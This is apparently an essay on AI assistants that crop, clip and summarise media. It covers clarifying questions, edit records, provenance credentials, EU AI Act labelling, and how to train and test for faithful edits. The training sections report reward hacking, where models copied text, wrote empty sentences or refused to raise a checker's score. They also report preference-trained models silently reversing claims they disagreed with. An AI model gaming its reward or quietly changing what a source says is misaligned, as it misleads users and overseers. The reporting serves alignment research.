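A question is useful only if different answers would lead to different edits. Suppose an editor wants a crop of the councillor's photograph but hasn't said where it will appear. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that it is for the article about residents' reactions and a 30% chance that it is for the staff directory. With invented scores for each result, the choice looks like this:

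| Crop | In the directory (30%) | In the article (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight, councillor only | 10 | −40 | −25 |
| Wide, with protesters | 6 | 10 | 8.8 |

If the assistant asks, it can choose the best crop for either use and score 10, which is 1.2 points more than the wide crop's average of 8.8. If interrupting the editor with a question subtracts 2 points, the assistant should deliver the wide crop without asking. But if protesters would be unacceptable in the directory and the wide crop scored −10 there, its average would fall to 4. The answer would then add 6 points, so the assistant should ask. Under OpenAI's written rule, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), the assistant similarly weighs the consequences of a wrong assumption against the user's time.

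Sometimes the assistant can find the answer itself, for example in a draft article in the same folder. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching and asking for several agents that share one person's attention. They treat notifying the person, answering and waiting as separate burdens. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the folder contains the answer, and a search finds it 80% of the time when it is there, the first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the second has only about a 13% chance, so the assistant should probably ask. While it waits for a reply, it can do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as transcribing the interview.

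An assistant can also guess and let the user correct the result. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that asking often adds nothing when corrections take little effort. On simulated household tasks, which didn't involve corrections, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. But a language model simulated the users, and their preferences were already defined. A real editor can see that a crop is too wide and ask for a tighter one, but can't restore a missing condition without knowing that the councillor stated one. Relying on corrections therefore works for matters of taste, but much less well for lost context.

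If the assistant needs to ask about the purpose of an edit, it should ask at the start. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of the instructions for office and programming tasks and supplied it later. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. The rate was 50% for agents that learned it three-tenths of the way through and 40% for those that never learned it. The study also let three models, all now out of date, decide for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked about halfway through, if they asked at all, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

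Questions can also make users less careful. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 180 people reviewed AI advice, and the assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. They were most likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so some of their extra trust was justified. An assistant that has asked an editor how long the clip should be must still flag the missing condition, since the editor may now be less likely to look for it.

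### When the user wants the slant

Many slanted edits are legitimate. A trailer leaves out the ending, as viewers expect. A lawyer argues one side in a brief, and the opposing lawyer answers it. A satirist can cut the councillor's speech into a song without anyone believing the councillor sang it. The assistant should make edits like these without comment.

Other cases need more care. A documentary trailer may make an interviewee's joke look like a confession. A satirical clip that looks like ordinary news footage may fool people who see it on another site, so the assistant could suggest making the joke more obvious or labelling the clip. A campaign is free to show an opponent's worst moment, but ending the councillor's answer at "clinic" gives the councillor a position they didn't take. The assistant could offer a version that keeps the condition, which would still let the campaign attack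 the councillor for being willing to close the clinic at all.

Privacy crops are unusual because keeping the image faithful would harm the person shown. Suppose a protester asks the editor to remove them from a photograph because they fear losing their job. The assistant should make the edit without lecturing. If cropping would remove the whole protest, the assistant can cover the protester's face instead, so that viewers still see that someone was there.

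Users have good reasons to want an assistant that stays out of such decisions. Selecting material is an editor's job, and the editor usually knows more than the assistant about the audience and the rest of the report. An assistant that objected to every unflattering clip of a politician would give its developer a say in political argument. It would also annoy users, who would turn off the warnings or trim the clip by hand, leaving the audience no better off.

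But the councillor and the viewers have no say in what the editor asks for. The editor has to spend time reading each flag, while most of the harm from a misleading clip falls on other people, so an editor who thinks only of convenience will want fewer flags than the warning rule recommends. Viewers can't check the clip against the source because they don't have it, and the councillor may learn of the clip only after thousands of people have seen it.

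The user's freedom is a strong argument against refusals and repeated warnings, but a weak one against a single short flag, which takes a few seconds to read and leaves the decision with the user. If the user reads the flag and presses "Keep", a second flag would add nothing, and in most cases the assistant should deliver the clip.

The assistant should decline only if the edit makes a real person appear to hold a position they don't, the user wants the audience to believe it, and the harm would be serious. If a rival's campaign has read the assistant's warning and still wants the clip without the condition for an advertisement on the night before an election, the assistant should refuse, explain why in a sentence and offer the version that includes the condition. It should make the clip without the condition for a journalism teacher who wants an example of bad editing.

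The assistant can't verify what users say about their purpose, and some will falsely claim to be teachers or satirists. A refusal also won't stop a campaign from trimming one clip by hand, which takes about a minute. It is a bigger obstacle when a campaign wants 500 clips from ten years of council meetings, because someone would have to find them all first.

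## Keeping a record and telling the audience

If the councillor complains about a clip, the editor can settle the matter by playing the full interview, provided someone has kept it. An assistant should therefore never overwrite a source file. It can also log each cut, and the editor can tell the audience about the cuts.

### A list of cuts

In non-destructive editing, the software leaves the original file untouched and stores the edit as a list of operations. Each operation refers to part of the original, by time for a recording and by coordinates for a picture. The software applies the list whenever it plays or exports the edit.

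Suppose the editor wants a ten-second version of the councillor's answer and a square crop of the photograph. The list could look like this:

| Source | Operation | Position | Content | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Keep | 2:10.0 to 2:13.0 | The reporter's question | Introduces the answer |
| Interview | Remove | 2:13.0 to 2:16.0 | Three seconds of a four-second pause | Councillor sounds more certain; editor told |
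| Interview | Keep | 2:16.0 to 2:23.0 | One second of silence, then "I will vote to close the clinic if the county pays for a new one" | Includes the condition |
| Interview | Remove | 2:23.0 to 2:26.2 | "If it does not, I will vote against" | Most viewers will infer this |
| Photograph | Keep | 900 by 900 pixels, starting 225 from the left | The councillor and the front row of protesters | Shows both sides |

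The software needs only the first three columns. The other two let a colleague review the cuts without replaying the interview. To restore the pause, the editor changes 2:16.0 to 2:13.0.

If somebody replaces the interview with a different version, the times in the list may point to the wrong words. To make such a change detectable, the assistant can store a hash of the source, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. A summary in new words needs a different kind of record, because nobody can rebuild it by cutting the source. For each sentence of the summary, the assistant can store the times or page numbers of the passages that support it.

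### Memories of edited pictures

If an original is lost, memory is a poor substitute for it. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI edits affect what people remember of a picture. The researchers showed 200 people in the United States 24 pictures, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. One group saw the same pictures again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had used AI to alter 12 of the 24, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing melting ice. The third group saw five-second AI-generated videos based on the original set, and the fourth saw videos based on the altered set.

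Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures. On the 12 that the researchers had altered for some groups, the results were:

| Second set | Average wrong answers out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 2.3 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.8 |
| Altered pictures | 3.8 |
| Videos made from the altered pictures | 4.6 |

People who saw the altered videos were also more confident in their wrong answers, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 for those who saw the originals twice.

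These edits redrew parts of the pictures, so the results may not apply to crops. The researchers also asked their questions within minutes, and some people may have confused the two sets. Still, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a realistic danger in which a phone automatically removes bystanders from a photograph without saving the original, and a witness later relies on the edited version.

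### Content Credentials

An edit list usually stays with the editor. Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and changes that can be embedded in the published version. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification defines standard names for common edits. "Cropped" and "deleted" both mean that areas of the content were removed, "trimmed" means that a stretch of time was removed, and "edited" covers editorial changes in general. In one example, a newspaper crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens the edges, and the record lists both changes and points to the original photograph.

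A C2PA record can be much vaguer than an edit list. C2PA provides a format for the exact times or rectangle that an action affected, but software can leave them out. The actions don't have to appear in the order the editor performed them. Unless the record is marked as complete, other edits may be missing from it.

Cutting the councillor's greeting and cutting the condition would both count as "trimmed". The standard has no separate name for joining two distant passages, so a splice would probably appear as a trim or a general edit. An assistant can be more specific in the optional description field, for example by writing "Removed the words 'if the county pays for a new one'".

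C2PA also recommends including a thumbnail of the original. The thumbnail could show viewers the protesters missing from a crop, but it could also expose a protester who asked to be removed. The editor would then have to redact the thumbnail, and the standard lists personal information as a reason for redaction.

Viewers may never see the credentials attached to a file. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) follows one AI-generated picture with credentials across five platforms. LinkedIn automatically displayed an icon that viewers could select for details. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared only after the user opted in, and seeing the details took another click.

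A screenshot doesn't carry the record, and a website can drop it when processing an upload. The audience then loses the list of actions, the signature and the pointer to the original. Software can sometimes recover the record by looking up an invisible watermark in the picture, but the recovered record won't cover later changes. A missing record is poor evidence of a misleading edit, because many genuine pictures never had a record.

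A valid record doesn't show that an edit is fair. The clip that ends at "clinic" could carry one, because the assistant did open the interview and trim it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) explains that valid credentials can document how someone produced a file without verifying that the event in it happened. Viewers may still take a credible record as proof that the content is true, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) links this risk to the label's wording and placement. The record is more useful to someone investigating a complaint, who can follow it to the source.

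*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that programs for checking credentials sometimes gave contradictory results for the same file, and that some signed files had become impossible to verify within months. It concluded that journalists and courts should not yet rely on the credential system, so a newsroom still needs its own originals and edit lists.

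### Notices that audiences can see

Editors have simpler ways to disclose a cut:

| Disclosure | What the audience learns | What the audience still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| An ellipsis in a quotation | Words are missing | Which words, and whether they matter |
| A visible transition, such as a flash of white | Two passages are separate | How far apart they were |
| "Edited for length" | Someone shortened the source | Where the cuts are |
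| A link to the full source | Where to check | What is missing, unless they follow the link |

None of these works well for the clip that ends at "clinic". A transition can't mark the cut because the clip has no join. In print, the ellipsis in "I will vote to close the clinic …" may make it look as if the councillor trailed off. "Edited for length" would also be true of a faithful clip, and it suggests that only the length changed.

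A link that opens the interview at 2:10 is better, since a viewer would hear the condition within seconds. But a viewer who suspects nothing has little reason to click. Few people in Møller and colleagues' study checked the assistant's answers against the video, although the video was in front of them.

Research on AI labels offers some indirect evidence about how audiences respond to disclosures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews several studies with mixed results. In one, labels lowered trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. Another found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. These labels concerned who wrote a text, so the studies don't show whether people understand an ellipsis or notice a flash of white.

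People may also look for the wrong signs, such as visual flaws, which a crop or cut of genuine footage needn't contain. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of visible edit histories on social media, 14 of the 15 viewers had come across posts they suspected were AI-generated. All 14 had looked for visual flaws, and nine also relied on platform labels.

A general label can also fail to correct a false impression. The altered pictures in the memory experiment were labeled "AI-enhanced image", and people still absorbed details from them. Every group saw a label, though, so the experiment can't show whether the errors would have been worse without one.

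A notice is more likely to help if it states what the edit left out, for example "The councillor will vote for closure only if the county pays for a new clinic." If there is room for that caption, the editor can usually restore the original words instead. Disclosure is most useful for changes the editor has good reason to keep, such as a shortened pause.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers, the organizations that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name. If a system generates or manipulates pictures, audio, video or text, its provider must mark the output so that software can read the mark and detect that AI was involved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how to apply the rule. They aren't binding, and only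 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rule authoritatively.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, so the rule now covers both old and new systems. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) says providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

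Many ordinary edits don't need to be marked. One exception to the marking rule covers standard editing, which prepares existing content for publication without generating anything new. This exception stops applying when a change materially affects the content's meaning, style or intent. Another exception covers systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The rule doesn't apply at all to software that only reproduces or arranges existing content, such as a playlist generator.

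The European Commission lists "minor cropping" among the exempt edits but says that AI-generated summaries of text need a mark, as does removing people from a picture if this changes its meaning. Cropping out the protesters arguably has the same effect, so the cropped picture probably needs a mark when it appears beside the article on residents' reactions. According to Paul, Weiss, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the rules exempts texts under about 150 words from watermarking, which would cover many summaries.

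### Genuine footage with a misleading splice

The guidelines' sections on marking and on deep fakes give no example of a misleading splice. Suppose an assistant splices the councillor's real words into "if the county pays for a new one, I will vote against". The assistant's provider could argue that it only arranged existing content, and that the Act's marking rule concerns synthetic content, whereas every sound in the clip is genuine.

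The guidelines support the opposite conclusion. The playlist exclusion applies only if the software neither creates anything new nor manipulates the content, and altering an existing recording counts as manipulation. Neither editing exception applies, because the splice reverses the councillor's position. The closest example in the guidelines is a composite video clip that changes how people, events or facts appear, and such a clip needs a mark. The provider should therefore mark the splice, although a court could disagree.

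The clip that ends at "clinic" is a less clear case. It also changes the meaning, but it is one continuous, unaltered excerpt, so the provider can argue more strongly that the assistant only reproduced existing content.

Under Article 50(4), deployers, the people or organizations that use an AI system professionally, have a separate duty to label deep fakes in a way the audience can see or hear without special tools. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles something existing, such as a person, place or event, and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". According to the European Commission, authenticity includes whether the content accurately shows the course of an event, and content can be a deep fake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone.

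A television station that used an assistant to make the splice would therefore probably have to label it. Article 50 wouldn't apply to a splice that people made without AI, such as the one in *Panorama*. The label also wouldn't have to explain the change, so viewers who saw the EU's icon for AI-modified content would learn that AI had altered the clip, but could still believe that the councillor had said those words in that order.

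Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The guidelines' examples include a newspaper's summary of an article about a town council decision. The label is unnecessary if a person has properly reviewed the text, including its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Checking the spelling isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. The exception doesn't cover deep fakes, so a splice would still need a label even if an editor approved it.

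On this reading, the rules apply as follows to edits that an assistant makes for a news organization:

| Edit | Mark for software | Label for the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Crop without the sky | No | No |
| Crop without the crowd, beside an article on residents' reactions | Probably | Possibly |
| Clip of the councillor's full answer | Probably not | No |
| Clip that ends at "clinic" | Unclear | Unclear |
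| Splice that reverses the councillor's position | Probably | Probably |
| Published summary, accurate or not | Yes, but short texts need no watermark under the code | Yes, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

A provider often can't know whether a cut will change the meaning, especially if the user hasn't said where the clip will appear. The provider could avoid this judgment by putting an invisible mark on every clip, but a detector would then report a faithful clip as AI-manipulated, and a politician embarrassed by it could dismiss it as fake. Publishing the edit list with the clip would let anyone check that the assistant had only trimmed the recording.

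## Training an assistant to edit faithfully

An assistant that chose faithful edits would need fewer checks and warnings. Developers often train editing models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. Current rewards for editing mostly measure something other than faithfulness.

### What current rewards measure

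MEDitor is a video-editing model that Ogata and colleagues trained alongside their MEDit-Bench dataset. It looks at frames from a video, reads the message the edit should convey, and lists the start and end times of the cuts to keep. Its reward compares these with a reference edit:

> reward = coverage + cut match
>
> coverage = time in both edits / time in either edit
>
> cut match = 2 × total overlap of the paired cuts / number of cuts in both edits

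The program pairs overlapping cuts and scores each pair from 0 to 1. The reward has a second term besides coverage because a model rewarded for coverage alone made 1.8 cuts per edit, while professionals made 11.5. With both terms, the model made 8.2.

Neither term depends on whether the edit is faithful to the footage. Suppose a reference edit has ten cuts of 12 seconds each, one of which contains the councillor's full promise. A model that copies the edit but drops the promise's three-second condition, "if the county pays for a new one", scores 1.95 out of 2, while one that keeps the condition but starts and ends every cut one second late scores 1.69.

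The reference edits may also be misleading. GPT-5 wrote all 2,931 training examples from 977 videos. If one of its edits stopped at "clinic", MEDitor would earn full marks for stopping there too and lose points for adding the condition.

Rewards for summaries can have the same gap. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a score for covering the right topics with one for length. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for summaries that help a program predict what a user will do. The summaries came to focus on the user's past activity, which was the best predictor, and included little from other sources.

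### Human preferences and entailment

Researchers have tried to reward better summaries for years. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The test was how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read it. A reward model then learned to give each summary a score that predicted these choices:

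> chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained a model to score summaries based on which ones people preferred. If one summary scores a point higher than another, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer it. The paper used these scores to train a summarizer, and people preferred even the smaller version's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time.

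The larger reward model detected some changes of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries, and too much training to raise scores from an earlier version made the summaries worse. Eventually that version gave its highest scores to the summaries people liked least.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model by rewarding summaries that an entailment checker classified as supported by the source, rather than summaries that people preferred. Human raters found 27.3% of summaries fully supported before this training and 56.6% after it.

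Some of that improvement came from leaving out details. The researchers inspected 60 summaries for which the checker's verdict had changed during training, and 27 had lost a detail. In one, "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". A smaller model raised its reward by writing summaries half as long as the human-written ones. Dropping a doubtful detail is often right, but this reward doesn't penalize a model for dropping a condition if the checker fails to detect the omission.

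### Learning from nearly identical summaries

In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers supply pairs of outputs, and training makes the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO needs no separate reward model.

Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, created such pairs automatically. A model wrote two very similar summaries of each document, and two checkers scored them, one for similarity to the source and the other for entailment. The researchers kept a pair only if both checkers gave the same summary the higher score, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs.

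On one-sentence news summaries, an older model called BART improved from 61.9 to 86.6 on a separate factuality score. Llama 3.2 started at 86.1 and gained 2.6 points. Training on pairs of similar summaries worked better than training on dissimilar pairs, which raised BART's score to 72.0. When two summaries differ by a few words, the model has less opportunity to learn an irrelevant difference in style.

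By contrast, training on people's overall preferences lowered the factuality score of all three models tested that way, in one case from 84.9 to 73.1. But in seven of eight comparisons, ChatGPT preferred the original models' summaries to those of models trained with Ye and colleagues' method, apparently because the original models' summaries contained more detail.

Preference training can teach a model to change what a source says. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. In each pair, one claim agreed with what models tend to believe and the other conflicted with it. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, and may add a clearly separate disclaimer.

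Before DPO, Tulu 3 8B was faithful to documents it disagreed with 6.3 percentage points less often than to other documents. After DPO, the gap was 26.1 points. When the larger Tulu 3 70B summarized safety-related documents it disagreed with, it silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of the summaries. If the councillor wrongly said that a vaccine was dangerous, a model like this might write that the councillor had called it safe.

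Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data often marked faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse choice. They rebuilt the pairs so that the faithful summary won and repeated the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

### Building pairs from one removal

Based on these results, a developer could teach an assistant about context loss. The developer takes an edit that people have confirmed is sound and makes a copy with one thing missing, such as a condition, a speaker's name or a bystander. If the removal changes what people conclude about the source, the developer trains the assistant to choose the sound version over the copy.

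*TrueBrief* (2026) describes a similar method that inserts false names or unsupported statements into good summaries. Training on these pairs helped models with fewer than 3 billion parameters more than it helped larger ones. These pairs teach a model what not to add, so they can't replace pairs in which something is missing.

If every removal in the training data were harmful, the model would learn to keep everything. *Focus On Facts* (2026) gives an example from a model that measures how similar two texts are. After that model was trained to reward nearly complete retention of facts, the correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their sources fell from an already weak 0.206 to 0.020.

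The developer therefore needs cases where the same removal does no harm:

| What the edit removes | Misleading case: prefer the sound version | Harmless case: prefer the shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| "if the county pays for a new one" | The clip runs by itself | A presenter has just stated the condition |
| "A patients' group said" | The summary now presents a complaint as fact | The heading is "What the patients' group told us" |
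| The protesters in the photograph | The crop appears beside an article on residents' reactions | The crop appears in a staff directory |

The model needs to see the surrounding material because the crop alone doesn't distinguish the article from the directory. Training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases stops the model from learning to always prefer the longer version.

People should label at least some of the pairs by answering questions from the source and from each edit. Ye and colleagues' agreement filter may not work well here, because two checkers that ignore omissions can agree and both be wrong.

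### A combined reward

A developer who prefers reinforcement learning could use a reward such as:

> reward = usefulness − a × meaning change − b × needless warnings

Usefulness, from 0 to 10, covers whether the edit does what the user asked and plays well. A flag that tells the user something important adds to it. Meaning change runs from 0 for none to 1 for a complete change on an important point. The weights *a* and *b* set how much each fault costs. The scores and weights below are invented:

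| Version of the councillor's clip | Usefulness | Meaning change | Needless warnings | Reward if a = 1, b = 1 | Reward if a = 10, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at "clinic" | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| Includes the condition | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Includes the condition, with the flag "This clip may lack context" | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

With the lighter weight on meaning change, the model would learn to make the misleading clip because it is punchier. The clip that keeps the condition is the best choice when *a* is above 2.

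That assumes a perfect checker. Fox and colleagues tested a checker that compared a medical note with a list of facts in one request. It found 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of flawless notes. If the same rates applied here, the average penalty would be 0.369*a* for the misleading clip and 0.062*a* for the sound one, so the weight would have to exceed about 6.5.

Raising the penalty's weight helps only if the checker detects each kind of omission at least some of the time. If it never detects when a condition from the reporter's question has been dropped, the penalty for dropping one is zero at any weight, and the model can learn to leave such conditions out.

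### How models game the reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show how quickly a reasonable reward can go wrong. They trained models to answer questions from supplied passages and rewarded the share of sentences that a checker found supported. The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions:

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
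|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% |

A sentence is "empty" if the question alone would support it. For example, "The song was released" is an empty reply to a question about a song. Each time a penalty blocked one shortcut, the model learned another.

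The proposed remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if the model wrote it, it says more than the question did, and the passages support it. It also scores each sentence separately, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate in the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement on one set, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

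The method has limits for an editing assistant. It made models less willing to refuse, even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and none of its tests checks for omissions. A clip also has to copy its source. The equivalent shortcut in clipping is to keep far too much, because a clip of the whole interview can't leave out a condition the speaker set.

A vague summary sentence such as "The councillor discussed the clinic" is safe but, like an empty sentence, tells readers almost nothing. When Pham and colleagues removed their test for empty sentences, the share of such sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. An editing reward can apply a similar test by giving no credit for a sentence that a reader could have guessed from the request.

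Penalizing *excessive length* can make a summary less useful. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards a summary for the information that another model can recover from it, then subtracts a penalty for length. But *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports that a length penalty shortened summaries of mathematical reasoning and badly hurt the accuracy of the answers that relied on them. Since an editor usually sets a time limit, the reward can reject clips that exceed it without favoring clips that are shorter still. Training then doesn't encourage the model to cut a condition that fits within the limit.

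An assistant may learn to warn constantly because flagging missing information is easier than restoring it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that left out important information because of a user's stored preference for short answers. A one-line instruction cut Gemini's rate of silent omission from 54% to 5%, but its rate of missing information fell only from 68% to 58%, because it mostly flagged the gaps instead of filling them. Having it decide what the answer must include before writing reduced the rate of missing information to 44%. An editing reward should therefore count a flag as needless whenever the assistant could have restored the missing words within the length limit.

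A checker may ignore some errors by design. Fox and colleagues' company used a judge that was instructed not to count information missing from a medical note as an error. This is sensible for a tool that looks only for fabrications, but a model trained on its verdicts could omit an allergy without being penalized.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) offers a possible remedy. It replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. Changing "county" to "state" in the interview, for example, would make a summary that mentioned the county much less likely, but would barely affect one that omitted the condition. Given two summaries, only one of which included a particular fact, the method correctly identified the one that omitted it about 76% to 83% of the time. The method can't determine whether an omission matters,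 and its test used only 80 pairs.

Developers can also keep one checker out of training, as Pham and colleagues did, and use it to test whether the assistant has really improved. If scores from the checker used in training keep rising while scores from the held-out checker fall, they should stop training.

### Written principles or scored examples

A developer can also describe a good edit to an AI judge in words and use the judge's scores as the reward. The best evidence for this method on an editing task comes from Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who trained models to summarize conversations in their paper *Beyond Overlap Metrics*. Their judge applied four principles: covering the key information (40% of the score), understanding what speakers imply, including sarcasm (30%), not changing the meaning (20%), and being concise (10%).

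In summaries of short English chats, adding these principles to the reward raised the share of supported claims from 68.5% to 83.5%. Word overlap with human-written summaries fell by one point. The evaluation checked only claims that the summaries made, so it doesn't show whether the summaries left out conditions stated in the chats.

The principles were one of four parts of the reward, with about 36% of the total weight. If every part used the same scale, the principle against changing the meaning would account for only about 7% of the reward. A misleading summary would probably lose points under the other principles too, but a developer who cares most about faithfulness should give that principle more weight.

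Written principles can explain why a removal matters, so a judge can apply them to a case nobody anticipated. Poorly worded principles can backfire, however. When Zahraei and colleagues added a faithfulness instruction to the prompt, without further training, most models improved but five of fifteen got worse. One of these, Gemma 3 12B, had been reporting claims accurately and adding separate disclaimers. The instruction banned the disclaimers, and the model became less faithful on sensitive topics.

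Scored examples avoid the problem of wording, and they can capture judgments that editors find hard to explain. But a model may learn the wrong preference from them, such as favoring longer summaries, and nobody can find the mistake by reading a rule. Ye and colleagues' results show that well-chosen pairs can work for summaries. It is unclear which approach would work better for crops and clips, because the evidence on faithfulness comes from text. No study described here trained the same model both ways on the same editing task.

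The two can also be combined. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) used 46 labelled items to write a checklist for judging summaries of conversations. One check is whether a summary leaves out something "whose absence makes something it does state misleading", such as the condition attached to a decision. A newsroom could label a few dozen of its own edits in an afternoon, draft a checklist from them, and use it to choose the training pairs.

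## Testing an assistant's faithfulness

An assistant may handle its training examples well and still fail on new material, so a developer needs to test it on sources it hasn't seen. Some should contain an element that changes the meaning if it is removed. The tester should choose these elements in advance, to know what to look for in each edit.

### Matched test cases

As in training, each source that contains such an element needs a harmless counterpart, or control. Otherwise an assistant could get full marks by never removing anything. These pairs are invented:

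| What the cut removes | Source where the cut misleads | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | "I'll back the new road if it avoids the school." | "The new road opens in May, if anyone's wondering." |
| A sign of sarcasm | A treasurer laughs and says, "Sure, I stole the money." | A treasurer laughs at a squealing microphone, then says, "Sure, I wrote the minutes." |
| A bystander | A cookery teacher stands beside a child who is holding a knife | A stranger walks past a child who is holding a balloon |
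| A speaker label | "Manager, reading out a complaint: 'The staff are rude.'" | "Manager, reading out a notice: 'We open at nine.'" |

The "if" in the first control doesn't limit the claim, because the road will open in May whether or not anyone is wondering. An assistant that has only learned to keep every "if" will waste time keeping this one.

The request should give the assistant a reason to make the cut, such as a time limit or a required picture shape. In half of the cases where the cut would mislead, this limit can leave just enough room for the element that the cut would remove, so a good assistant keeps it. In the other half, the element should not fit, so the assistant has to warn the user or offer something else.

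Testers should include some requests to reorder events, because models rarely reorder footage unprompted. In the MEDit-Bench data, Ogata and colleagues found at least one shot out of chronological order in 26.1% of the professional edits. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made 180 edits each and never changed the order.

Matched cases have worked well in other kinds of test. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) presents each question in four versions, one alone and the others with a misleading hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. A model that ignores all hints does well with the misleading one but gains nothing from the correct one. The test takes 800 of its questions from public benchmarks, so some models may have seen them before. An editing test built on famous speeches would have the same weakness, since a model could know from news coverage what the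 speaker meant. Testers can avoid this by using new recordings and keeping them private.

### Four rates

Call a source "risky" if the tempting cut would mislead people. A tester can then report four rates:

- *Meaning changed* is the share of risky sources whose edits leave a false impression.
- *Needed flag missed* is the share of those misleading edits that the assistant delivered without a flag.
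- *Needless flag raised* is the share of sound edits that came with a flag.
- *Task completed* is the share of all requests that produced a usable edit within the user's instructions.

Suppose four assistants each receive 100 risky sources and 100 controls:

| Assistant | Meaning changed | Needed flag missed | Needless flag raised | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every cut, never flags | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
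| Makes every cut, always flags | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Declines every request | 0% | None needed | None raised | 0% |
| Usually keeps the important element | 20% | 25% | 10% | 95% |

The last assistant changed the meaning in 20 edits and failed to flag 5 of them. It needlessly flagged 18 of its 180 sound edits and exceeded the time limit on 10 of the 200 requests.

Combining the rates into one score would be a mistake. If the tester weighted them equally and counted the blanks as perfect, the assistant that declines everything would score 75%, while the two that make every cut would score 50% each.

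The rates also don't predict what share of flags will be false in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of the sources are risky.

### Comparing two audiences

A tester can check whether an edit changed the meaning by running an audience test, which asks two groups the same questions. One group sees the full source, and the other sees the edit where it would normally appear. The tester assigns people to the groups at random, and nobody sees both versions, because someone who had seen the full source would remember what the edit left out.

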